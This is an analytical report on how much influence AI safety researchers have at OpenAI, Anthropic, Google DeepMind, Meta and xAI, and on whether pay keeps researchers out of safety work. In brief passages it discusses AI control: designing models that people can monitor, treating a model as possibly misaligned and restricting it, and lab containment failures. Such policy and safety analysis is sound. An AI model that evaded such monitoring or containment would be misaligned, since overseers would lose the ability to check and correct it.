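The main danger of the July merger is that Glaese now has to weigh safety against research before a disagreement reaches the chief executive. METR's inquiry showed how the two responsibilities can conflict. A head of research should protect intellectual property, and Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's. Korbak worried, as a safety researcher should, that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Separate leaders might each have argued their side to Altman, but one leader could settle the question without anybody else hearing it.

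Merging the teams also has advantages. A model's design partly determines whether people can monitor it, and researchers choose that design before training begins. A separate safety team that first sees the finished model can only ask the company to throw away a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars. Balesni was able to post Greenblatt's proposal in a company chat channel that included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist and the person best placed to act on it, though Balesni still lost his job.

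OpenAI also merges teams for reasons unrelated to safety. In November 2026 it disbanded its separate robotics team, moved the researchers into Chen's core research group and said this would speed up their work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team*. So merging a team with research isn't in itself a sign that the company cares little about the team's work. The comparison is limited, though, because safety staff, unlike a robotics team, may have to tell the head of research to stop.

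The August pause came only weeks after the merger and shows that OpenAI can stop training under the new structure. It is unclear whether OpenAI does so more readily than before, because no comparable accident happened under the old structure.

Counting public disagreements wouldn't settle the question either. In the invented figures below, safety researchers want to delay ten models. A separate head of safety would take all ten requests to the chief executive, while a joint head of research and safety would pass on only four.

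| Invented figures | Separate head of safety | Joint head of research and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Delays that researchers want | 10 | 10 |
| Requests that reach the chief executive | 10 | 4 |
| Delays granted | 3 | 4 |

The chief executive overrules the separate head seven times and the joint head never, so the separate head's company looks worse. The joint head does obtain one more delay than the separate head, but she has also turned down six requests that the chief executive never hears about, and these may include the most important one. An outsider would need to know what the researchers asked for, not just what their leader passed on.

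OpenAI could give its assessors that record, with the reason for each refusal. It could also let safety researchers go to the Safety and Security Committee without asking a research manager, and publish how often they do. Merging the teams would look more like a loss of power for safety staff if managers often moved them to capabilities work before a launch.

The clearest test would be whether OpenAI would give up a better model for safety reasons without an accident forcing it to. The less transparent designs that worried Balesni, Korbak and Wang could provide that test. If one proved more capable and OpenAI dropped it because its safety researchers objected, the merger would have given those researchers real influence over the company's most important decisions. They would have gained little from working more closely with research if OpenAI trained the model anyway and asked them to find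 a way to monitor it afterwards.

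## Has their standing risen or fallen at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

Anthropic's safety staff has grown since 2023 and in practice has more power to delay a model, although the company has weakened its written promise to pause. Google DeepMind's main safety team grew quickly up to 2024, but little has been made public about it since. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and says it held back a model in 2026 over safety. The few reports about xAI suggest that its small safety team has shrunk.

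### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to testing new models for dangerous abilities and strengthening safeguards as those abilities grew. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that the core pledge was that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, it would "stop building them".

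A pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate helps safety staff win arguments. Once Anthropic had made one, a researcher who could show that its safeguards were inadequate didn't also have to persuade the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a pause was worth the money.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Without a significant lead over its competitors, it would no longer pause for lack of safeguards. Futurism reported that one of its reasons was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and thought the change contradicted the company's whole purpose. The change is reasonable in one respect, because a lab that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But safety staff most need such a pledge in a close race, since a lab that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead.

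Safety staff can't rely much on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic had already softened this one once. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of protections for very dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without having fully defined level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it did define the abilities that would trigger level 4. The detailed tests it had also promised for warning signs were still missing.

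Anthropic now publishes risk reports that outsiders can criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI speeding up AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic staff with the same doubts could then cite METR's review.

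### What happened when safety staff raised an alarm

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. Rival labs were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time they needed, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). After almost a week of tests, the team decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

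The staff could evidently reach the chief executive, and he listened to them while under commercial pressure. But the delay was short, and the test results suited the company. If the tests had confirmed the danger, Anthropic might have had to weaken the model or wait much longer, and the team would have needed more influence to secure that.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Red Team, whose leader's job is to work out when a model is too dangerous to release. In Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned that companies without hard constraints can easily persuade themselves to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors.

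### The six-week training delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV.

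Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence of a change in priorities than OpenAI's pauses, which followed containment failures. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had admitted that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, and had urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

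Two of Anthropic's new rules could give safety staff more influence over research. The company is assessing major algorithmic advances before using them in training, to check whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had also wanted safety considered at that stage. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The fixed wait means safety staff don't have to ask for time to test each model.

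The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. By October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a METR study described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Suppose the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, and the models then improved at twice the old speed for the other 46 weeks of a year. The year's progress would equal

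46 × 2 = 92 weeks

of progress at the old speed. Even if the true figure is 1.3, it would equal about 60 weeks, which is still more than a full year. METR warns that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. But the calculation also flatters the delay, since work on existing models can continue while pretraining waits. Safety researchers have gained some time, though probably less than the acceleration has cost them.

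The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WSOC-TV, though other news may have contributed. On this occasion, at least, the delay didn't lower the value of shares held by staff who wanted it.

### Whether new colleagues help existing safety researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. By the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur.

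A hundred people are about 2% of the 5,300 who worked at Anthropic at the end of September. They could still be a large addition to its safety teams, but the company doesn't seem to publish a headcount for those. Some of the August group aren't doing safety work in the sense used here, because an engineer who stops a service from crashing makes it more reliable without preventing much harm. Security is closer to safety, since a thief who stole a model could remove its safeguards. There was plenty of security work to do, as Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

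Existing researchers don't necessarily get more resources when new colleagues join them, since they may all have to share the same chips. The newcomers may also outrank them, so an alignment researcher who has studied deception for years could end up working for someone new to the subject.

However, that manager might be very useful. A former head of pretraining knows which changes to a training run are practical, and her old colleagues are more likely to make them for her than for an alignment researcher they've never met. Well-paid newcomers could also help the whole team. Posted salaries are higher in reinforcement learning, so if engineers who move from there keep their pay, alignment researchers will have a good argument for a raise.

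I think the reassignments have raised the standing of safety work at Anthropic more than the standing of the people who were already doing it. The gain will be brief if the engineers return to their old teams when pretraining starts. If most of them stay, and experienced safety researchers lead some of the new projects, safety will look like a better career there.

Anthropic's existing safety researchers have a powerful person above them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November that he leads much of the company's safety work, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Few executives could take a problem to Amodei more easily. But McCandlish is also the company's chief architect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so, like Mia Glaese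 at OpenAI, he may have to weigh safety against research himself.

### METR's access to Anthropic

By 15 October Anthropic had begun to carry out its September promise of access for outside evaluators. It had given six METR staff office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

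METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a removal without revealing what was removed. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei had promised Anthropic wouldn't remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

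These terms could protect safety staff as well as the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. A researcher who tells METR about a problem is therefore doing what the company asked. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak lost his job after a dispute over how he had communicated with METR. An Anthropic executive who ignores a researcher's warning also risks METR later publishing the same concern.

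The ban on seeing model architecture seriously limits evaluators who want to know whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors, but it says it can share details approved internally for release to METR when the risk justifies doing so. METR already keeps the six researchers separate from its other researchers, who can't see their work.

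Redactions can also make a published report much less useful. For the separate study of Anthropic's research speed, METR had internal company data and staff interviews, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae. McCandlish admitted that this made the study harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to speed up. His reason is plausible, but readers have to take METR's word for its main conclusion.

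Six people also can't look at everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares the six with the much larger teams that examine big banks, and expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. At Anthropic's September headcount, each evaluator would have to cover nearly 900 employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access it promised.

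### Whether Anthropic's culture matches its reputation

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, safety staff help Anthropic recruit, which gives it a commercial reason to treat them well. thezvi suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture.

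In an earlier post, thezvi wrote that technical staff at Anthropic show a much greater sense of responsibility than those at other labs. But he had also met people there who expected to muddle through because they were better at running things than their rivals, and who thought the remaining problems were ordinary engineering. He believes much of the company doesn't share the safety culture it is known for. His evidence comes from conversations, so it can't establish how common either attitude is.

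*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher. It argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, then, without clearly acknowledging the change, released models that advanced the frontier. It advises potential recruits to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab. That is sensible advice for someone comparing job offers, because a company's reputation is a poor guide to how much authority or computing power a particular team would have. Safety researchers may still be better off at Anthropic than elsewhere. Evan Hubinger was able to agree publicly with Jacob Coxon's criticism while leading alignment science there, which few companies would welcome from a senior manager.

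### Google DeepMind's two main safety groups

Google DeepMind divides much of its safety work between two groups. AGI Safety and Alignment studies severe risks from future systems and tests models for dangerous abilities, while Gemini Safety works on safety training for current Gemini models. In August 2024 the leaders of AGI Safety and Alignment wrote that both groups belonged to an organisation run by Anca Dragan. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was AGI Safety and Alignment's executive sponsor. A founder's support probably helps, but a sponsor doesn't necessarily manage the team or decide whether models are released.

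The same leaders reported that AGI Safety and Alignment had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, a total of about 90% in less than two years. They did not give headcounts, and Google was also hiring for Gemini at the time, so it is unclear whether safety grew as a share of its researchers. Google DeepMind was still advertising jobs on the team in 2026.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually detailed, 145-page approach to technical safety that concentrates on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, researchers would first try to train a model to have the right goals, then monitor it and restrict its access as if that training had failed. That second step is why the company recruits people to work on control.

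It is impossible to say whether the standing of Google's safety staff has risen since 2024, because I know of no public case in which Google delayed a Gemini model over their objections, and no figures for their compute or for how many of them leave. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before it published the model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. If safety staff wanted the card to come out first, they didn't get their way.

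### Meta's Responsible AI team and the Muse delay

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. It moved most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible development across the company. Much of the team's work was on problems such as bias, so it was closer to AI ethics than to research on catastrophic risks. Its members kept their jobs and moved closer to the products, but they no longer had a leader whose main responsibility was to find faults in those products.

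In February 2025 Meta published a framework under which it would stop developing a system that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce. That should help anyone at Meta who finds such a risk, provided the company asks the right people to look for it. But its hiring that summer suggested other priorities, because the best-known recruits to its new AI lab had built models.

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that Meta was careful enough on its own. The delay is a good sign for Meta's safety staff if their test results prompted it and they decided when the problem was fixed. If executives were mainly worried about bad publicity so soon after the Hugging Face attack, it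 is weak evidence of the staff's influence.

### Safety work at xAI

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. When it introduced itself in 2023, the safety specialist it named was an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It later hired safety staff of its own. In January 2026 CNN reported that this team, already small compared with those at other labs, had recently lost several people. The departures came shortly before users got xAI's Grok model to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The next month former employees told The Verge that the safety organisation was effectively dead and that Musk associated safety with censorship.

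People who leave a company unhappy may exaggerate, and it's unclear from the reports how many safety staff remained or whether xAI replaced those who left. But xAI's release record also suggests that safety staff had little power. The company launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and didn't publish a model card until August.

xAI has cooperated with outsiders to some extent. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it has given METR access and free use of its models for evaluations and research. Along with Google and Meta, it also signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports. thezvi doubts that such requirements would achieve much at a reluctant company, because he can't see how to write rules for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

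### How the four companies compare

The table shows changes since 2023. At Anthropic, the entry for power to delay is mixed because the company dropped its pledge but later delayed a training run. The company's figure for safety's share of compute covers only one week, so it can't show a rise or a fall. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge the direction of change, even where the current position looks strong or weak.

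| Company | Reporting line | Headcount | Compute | Power to delay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unknown | Rise | Unknown | Mixed | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Unknown | Rise, up to 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Fall, in 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Rise, by its own account | Unknown |
| xAI | Unknown | Fall, in early 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

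## Do pay and status keep researchers who take AI risk seriously out of safety work?

Pay probably keeps some worried researchers in capabilities work, especially experienced lab staff with many unvested shares, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Pay doesn't explain why most newcomers fail to get into safety work, since the best-known training programmes reject more than nine applicants in ten. There is even less evidence that low status keeps people out. Many researchers also have reasons for staying in capabilities work that equal pay wouldn't change.

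### What would have to be true

The claim is that some capabilities researchers accept the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe and would move to safety work if it offered equal pay and status. For this to be true of someone, they must believe that safety research would reduce the danger, a safety team must be willing to hire them, and the safety job must offer less pay or status than their current one.

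Posted salary bands suggest that some moves from capabilities to safety work within a lab mean a large pay cut, while others mean none. Anyone who leaves a lab also gives up unvested shares. A loss of status is harder to show, because the surveys of researchers don't measure esteem. But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage people who would otherwise apply there.

Suppose *v* is the largest yearly pay cut a researcher would accept in order to do safety work, and *g* is the cut they would actually face. The researcher moves if *v* is greater than *g*. The claim is therefore true only of people for whom

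0 < *v* < *g*

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, everyone worries about AI risk, could get a safety job and would lose $250,000 a year by taking it.

| Largest pay cut they would accept | Researchers | With a $250,000 cut | With equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Stay | Stay |
| $100,000 | 35 | Stay | Move |
| $400,000 | 25 | Move | Move |

Of the 75 who stay, 35 do so because of pay. An outsider who saw only that 75 worried people were still doing capabilities work couldn't tell whether pay kept 35, none or all of them there. Halving the pay cut to $125,000 wouldn't get any of them to move to safety work, so a partial pay rise for safety staff might appear to prove that pay doesn't matter.

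### What scientists give up for work they value

In economics, a compensating differential is a difference in pay that makes up for something else about a job. Employers usually have to pay extra for night shifts, and they can pay less for work that people especially want to do. Lower pay in safety work may deter researchers, but it may also have arisen because so many people want the work that employers can fill posts at lower salaries.

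The clearest measurement of the idea among scientists is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which concerns the freedom to publish. Some companies let their researchers publish and others don't. Comparing salaries across scientists could give the wrong answer, because the best ones may get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern instead compared offers made to the same person, using a survey of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had received several job offers before accepting one.

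Two invented scientists show why this matters.

| Invented offers | Job that allows publishing | Job that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $95,000 | $110,000 |
| Weaker scientist | $70,000 | $80,000 |

If a stronger scientist is offered $95,000 for a job that allows publishing and $110,000 for one that doesn't, and a weaker scientist is offered $70,000 and $80,000 for the same jobs, publishing would cost the stronger scientist $15,000 and the weaker one $10,000. But if the stronger scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the other, comparing only their salaries makes publishing seem to raise pay by $15,000.

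Stern found that offers from employers that allowed publishing tended to pay less, though the pattern depended on comparing offers made to the same person. The pay difference may understate how much scientists value publishing, because a company that takes part in open science can learn of useful discoveries sooner and may share the extra profit with its researchers.

Scientists vary a great deal in how much pay they would give up to be able to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates who believed they were very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give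 up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries than other candidates even for jobs that allowed it. Similarly, outstanding researchers might accept a large pay cut to work on AI safety and still want more than a non-profit can offer.

Able people take worse-paid jobs they like. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* describes research that followed more than 2,000 science and engineering PhDs for nearly a decade. Many of the most able chose young start-ups over large technology companies, even though they earned less at the start-ups. Some wanted the experience because they hoped to found companies later, so part of the pay cut was an investment in their careers.

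AI researchers may behave differently because they would give up much more pay. In the invented example, the stronger scientist gives up 14% of the higher salary. A reinforcement learning researcher who moved from Anthropic to METR would give up about 42%, going by the midpoints of the salary bands, even before counting shares. Stern's biologists were also choosing a new job, whereas a lab researcher has to leave one that may already have made them rich on paper.

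Publishing also benefits the scientist who does it, while nearly all the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people. Suppose a researcher believes their safety work would lower the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, and would pay $10 to lower their own risk of death by that much. A purely selfish researcher would give up at most $10 to do the work, even though it would be worth $80 billion if all eight billion people valued the reduction as much. Most people care about others to some extent, but a researcher can sincerely want the problem solved and still be unwilling to give up several hundred thousand dollars a year in salary to work on it.

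Nobody appears to have done a version of Stern's study for AI, which would record every job offer, including shares, that researchers receive from safety and capabilities teams.

### Signs that money holds people back

No one seems to have published a survey on why worried capabilities researchers haven't switched to safety work, so the only direct evidence is a few remarks and career moves.

METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more lab employees might join METR if governments set up a clear system of regulation, even though METR pays similar salaries and offers no shares. His comments, first reported by Business Insider, appear in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. If he is right, giving outside evaluators a bigger role could attract some people without a pay rise.

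Meta's best-known recruits in 2025 moved from one capabilities job to another, so its very large offers are only indirect evidence that pay keeps people from moving into safety work.

A more relevant case is Anthropic, which moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work in 2026. They stayed with the same employer, so they presumably kept their shares. But the company arranged the moves, so it is unclear how many had wanted to switch earlier, or what had stopped them.

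Anthropic's stock market listing may provide a better test. If unvested shares are keeping worried researchers in their jobs, some should leave for safety jobs elsewhere once their shares vest and they can sell them. Counting departures wouldn't be enough, because newly rich researchers may also retire or start companies. A more informative study would compare worried researchers who have a lot left to vest with similar colleagues who have little.

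Some researchers may stay in capabilities work so they can donate to safety work later. METR, however, refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees.

Money can also be an obstacle for people outside the labs. A typical move into safety takes a year or more, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026). One common route is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Its 12-week winter 2027 programme offers a stipend of $19,200, plus housing and food. A software engineer on $200,000 would earn about $46,000 in that time. Someone with children and a mortgage might not be able to absorb the loss of income.

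Participants in a newer scheme give up less pay. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a MATS residency that takes up to 30 independent researchers a year and pays them $155,000–285,000 a year for six months to two years. Most software engineers could live well on that, but even the maximum is far below what Anthropic offers for reinforcement learning jobs.

### Why jobs go unfilled while applicants are turned away

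METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and would like to be many times larger. Its unfilled jobs suggest that a high salary isn't enough to attract enough people, but pay may still matter, because METR can't match the shares that AI labs offer.

The training programmes have the opposite problem.

| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
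| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | More than 2,000 | 32 | 1.6% at most |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | – | – | About 20% |

The MATS figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the PhD fellowship figures come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The other two rates come from *Roadmap*. SPAR is easier to get into because it is part-time, online and unpaid. Its 20% rate applies to people who applied to three to five projects.

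A person's chance of getting a place is higher than these rates, because people can apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people apply to the same four programmes and each programme accepts a different 50, each has an acceptance rate of 5%, but 20% of the applicants get a place.

MATS rejected some people because they lacked the right skills and others because it lacked room. Language models scored the applicants before mentors saw them. For the empirical track, where fellows run experiments, the formula was

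score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for experience in an adjacent field and 0.60 for experience in a distant one. An applicant with 8 out of 10 for everything would therefore score 8, 7.4 or 6.4 overall, so a good capabilities researcher would lose fairly little by coming from an adjacent field.

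MATS used the scores to reject about 60% of the people who had passed the first check, mainly to keep the number manageable for mentors, so many of those rejected may have been good enough. Mentors then ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list, which suggests places were scarce even for applicants mentors liked.

A shortage of experienced researchers can cause a surplus of junior applicants. Suppose an organisation has ten experienced researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors. It can take only 30 juniors, however much money it has, so if 600 apply it accepts 5%. If it can afford 100 researchers in all, 60 posts stay empty. Hiring one more experienced researcher would fill one of those posts and let it fill three more with juniors.

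A similar constraint seems to limit MATS, which planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows in *Summer 2026*. It has since gone from two programmes a year to three to train more people, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS reports that 75% of its fellows from before 2026 now work in AI safety. Anthropic said in one advertisement that over 40% of its earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, and gave a range of 25–50% in a later one. Both programmes choose very strong people, though, and some of them would have found safety jobs without the training.

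An experienced capabilities researcher is in a very different position from most of these applicants. *Roadmap* advises machine learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships or go straight for full-time jobs, and METR has money for such people. Acceptance rates therefore explain why many students and career-changers don't get into safety work, but not why a senior lab researcher stays in capabilities. A loss of pay remains a plausible reason for the senior researcher to stay.

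### What the employees' letter can't reveal

金融界 reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI might be developing too fast for people to control. They were worried enough to say so publicly, but they still worked at the labs.

The signatures don't show why signers who work on capabilities stay in that work. Some signers may already do safety work, and others may not be researchers. A capabilities researcher might want every lab to slow down together but think that leaving alone would achieve nothing, because a rival or a replacement would carry on. A colleague who was only waiting for shares to vest could sign the same letter. The list of signers also can't include people who had already resigned over the risks, and it may leave out employees who agreed but feared for their jobs.

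A survey could give signers in capabilities work a hypothetical choice between their present job and a safety job with the same salary and shares, then lower the safety job's pay until they refused it. Anyone who rejected the equal offer would have a reason other than pay to stay. People might exaggerate the sacrifice they would make, so it would also help to check later which of them had moved to safety work.

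### Reasons that equal pay wouldn't change

Joe Carlsmith left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and principles its Claude models should have. Carlsmith (2025) wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster.

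Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. A careful lab can study its newest models and publish what it learns, tell the public about dangers that outsiders can't see, and support regulation from a position of authority. He expects Anthropic to do enough of this to outweigh the harm it does by adding to the race, though he is wary of counting on it to do so if that would cripple its business. He also thinks someone can do good inside a company that does harm overall.

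Carlsmith wasn't choosing between capabilities and safety work, and money may still have influenced his move. He acknowledged that a high salary and shares could distort his judgement, and planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. One reader accused him of talking himself into a job he knew was wrong, while another thought he had weighed the objections differently. Outsiders can't easily tell which reader is right, and people don't always know their own motives.

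People can also stay in capabilities jobs because they believe they can influence labs from inside. In a discussion of whether safety researchers should work at labs, one commenter argued that an engineer worried about AI risk takes a job that would otherwise go to someone unconcerned. Such an engineer might learn of dangerous projects that the safety team doesn't hear about, and colleagues may find an engineer's fears harder to dismiss than those of someone whose whole job is safety. 80,000 Hours also defended lab jobs in that discussion, and said that even those outside safety could be the best career step for some of its readers.

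The argument depends on somebody else doing the capabilities work about as well, so it is weakest for the researchers who earn the most. If Epoch AI is right about superstars, labs pay them so much because nobody else would do the work as well. Losing one might slow a lab down considerably. An ordinary engineer is easier to replace but probably has less influence over the company's decisions.

Other researchers may doubt that safety work would help. Carlsmith doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for building AI far more intelligent than people. He thinks the best available plan is to get lucky or to have less powerful AI systems solve the problem, and he concludes that the world should restrain development and do more safety research. Another researcher could read this assessment and decide that a safety job isn't worth a pay cut, or that campaigning for a treaty would achieve more.

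People who believe in safety research may still doubt a particular project. Carlsmith describes the objection to his own new job that telling a model not to take over the world is easy, and the hard part is getting it to obey. He gives the objection some weight, but thinks badly chosen instructions could be dangerous even if a model followed them, and that he is especially well suited to the work.

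Poor fit is another reason to stay in capabilities work. A pretraining engineer who is excellent at keeping thousands of chips running might be a mediocre interpretability researcher and dislike the work. Higher pay might persuade that engineer to switch, but it wouldn't improve their research. A security or infrastructure job on a safety team would suit them better, if one were available.

Some people object to safety work at labs on principle. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world. Ellen also thinks safety researchers' methods make the company's products more useful, and their findings about dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Ellen adds that impressive safety research helps the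 labs recruit idealistic people and win over politicians, and that managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for.

Someone who accepted all this wouldn't join a lab's safety team at any salary. They would also be uncomfortable on its capabilities teams, so the objection mainly explains why some people outside the labs who worry about AI risk don't apply to work there. It wouldn't necessarily stop them from doing safety research at a university or non-profit.
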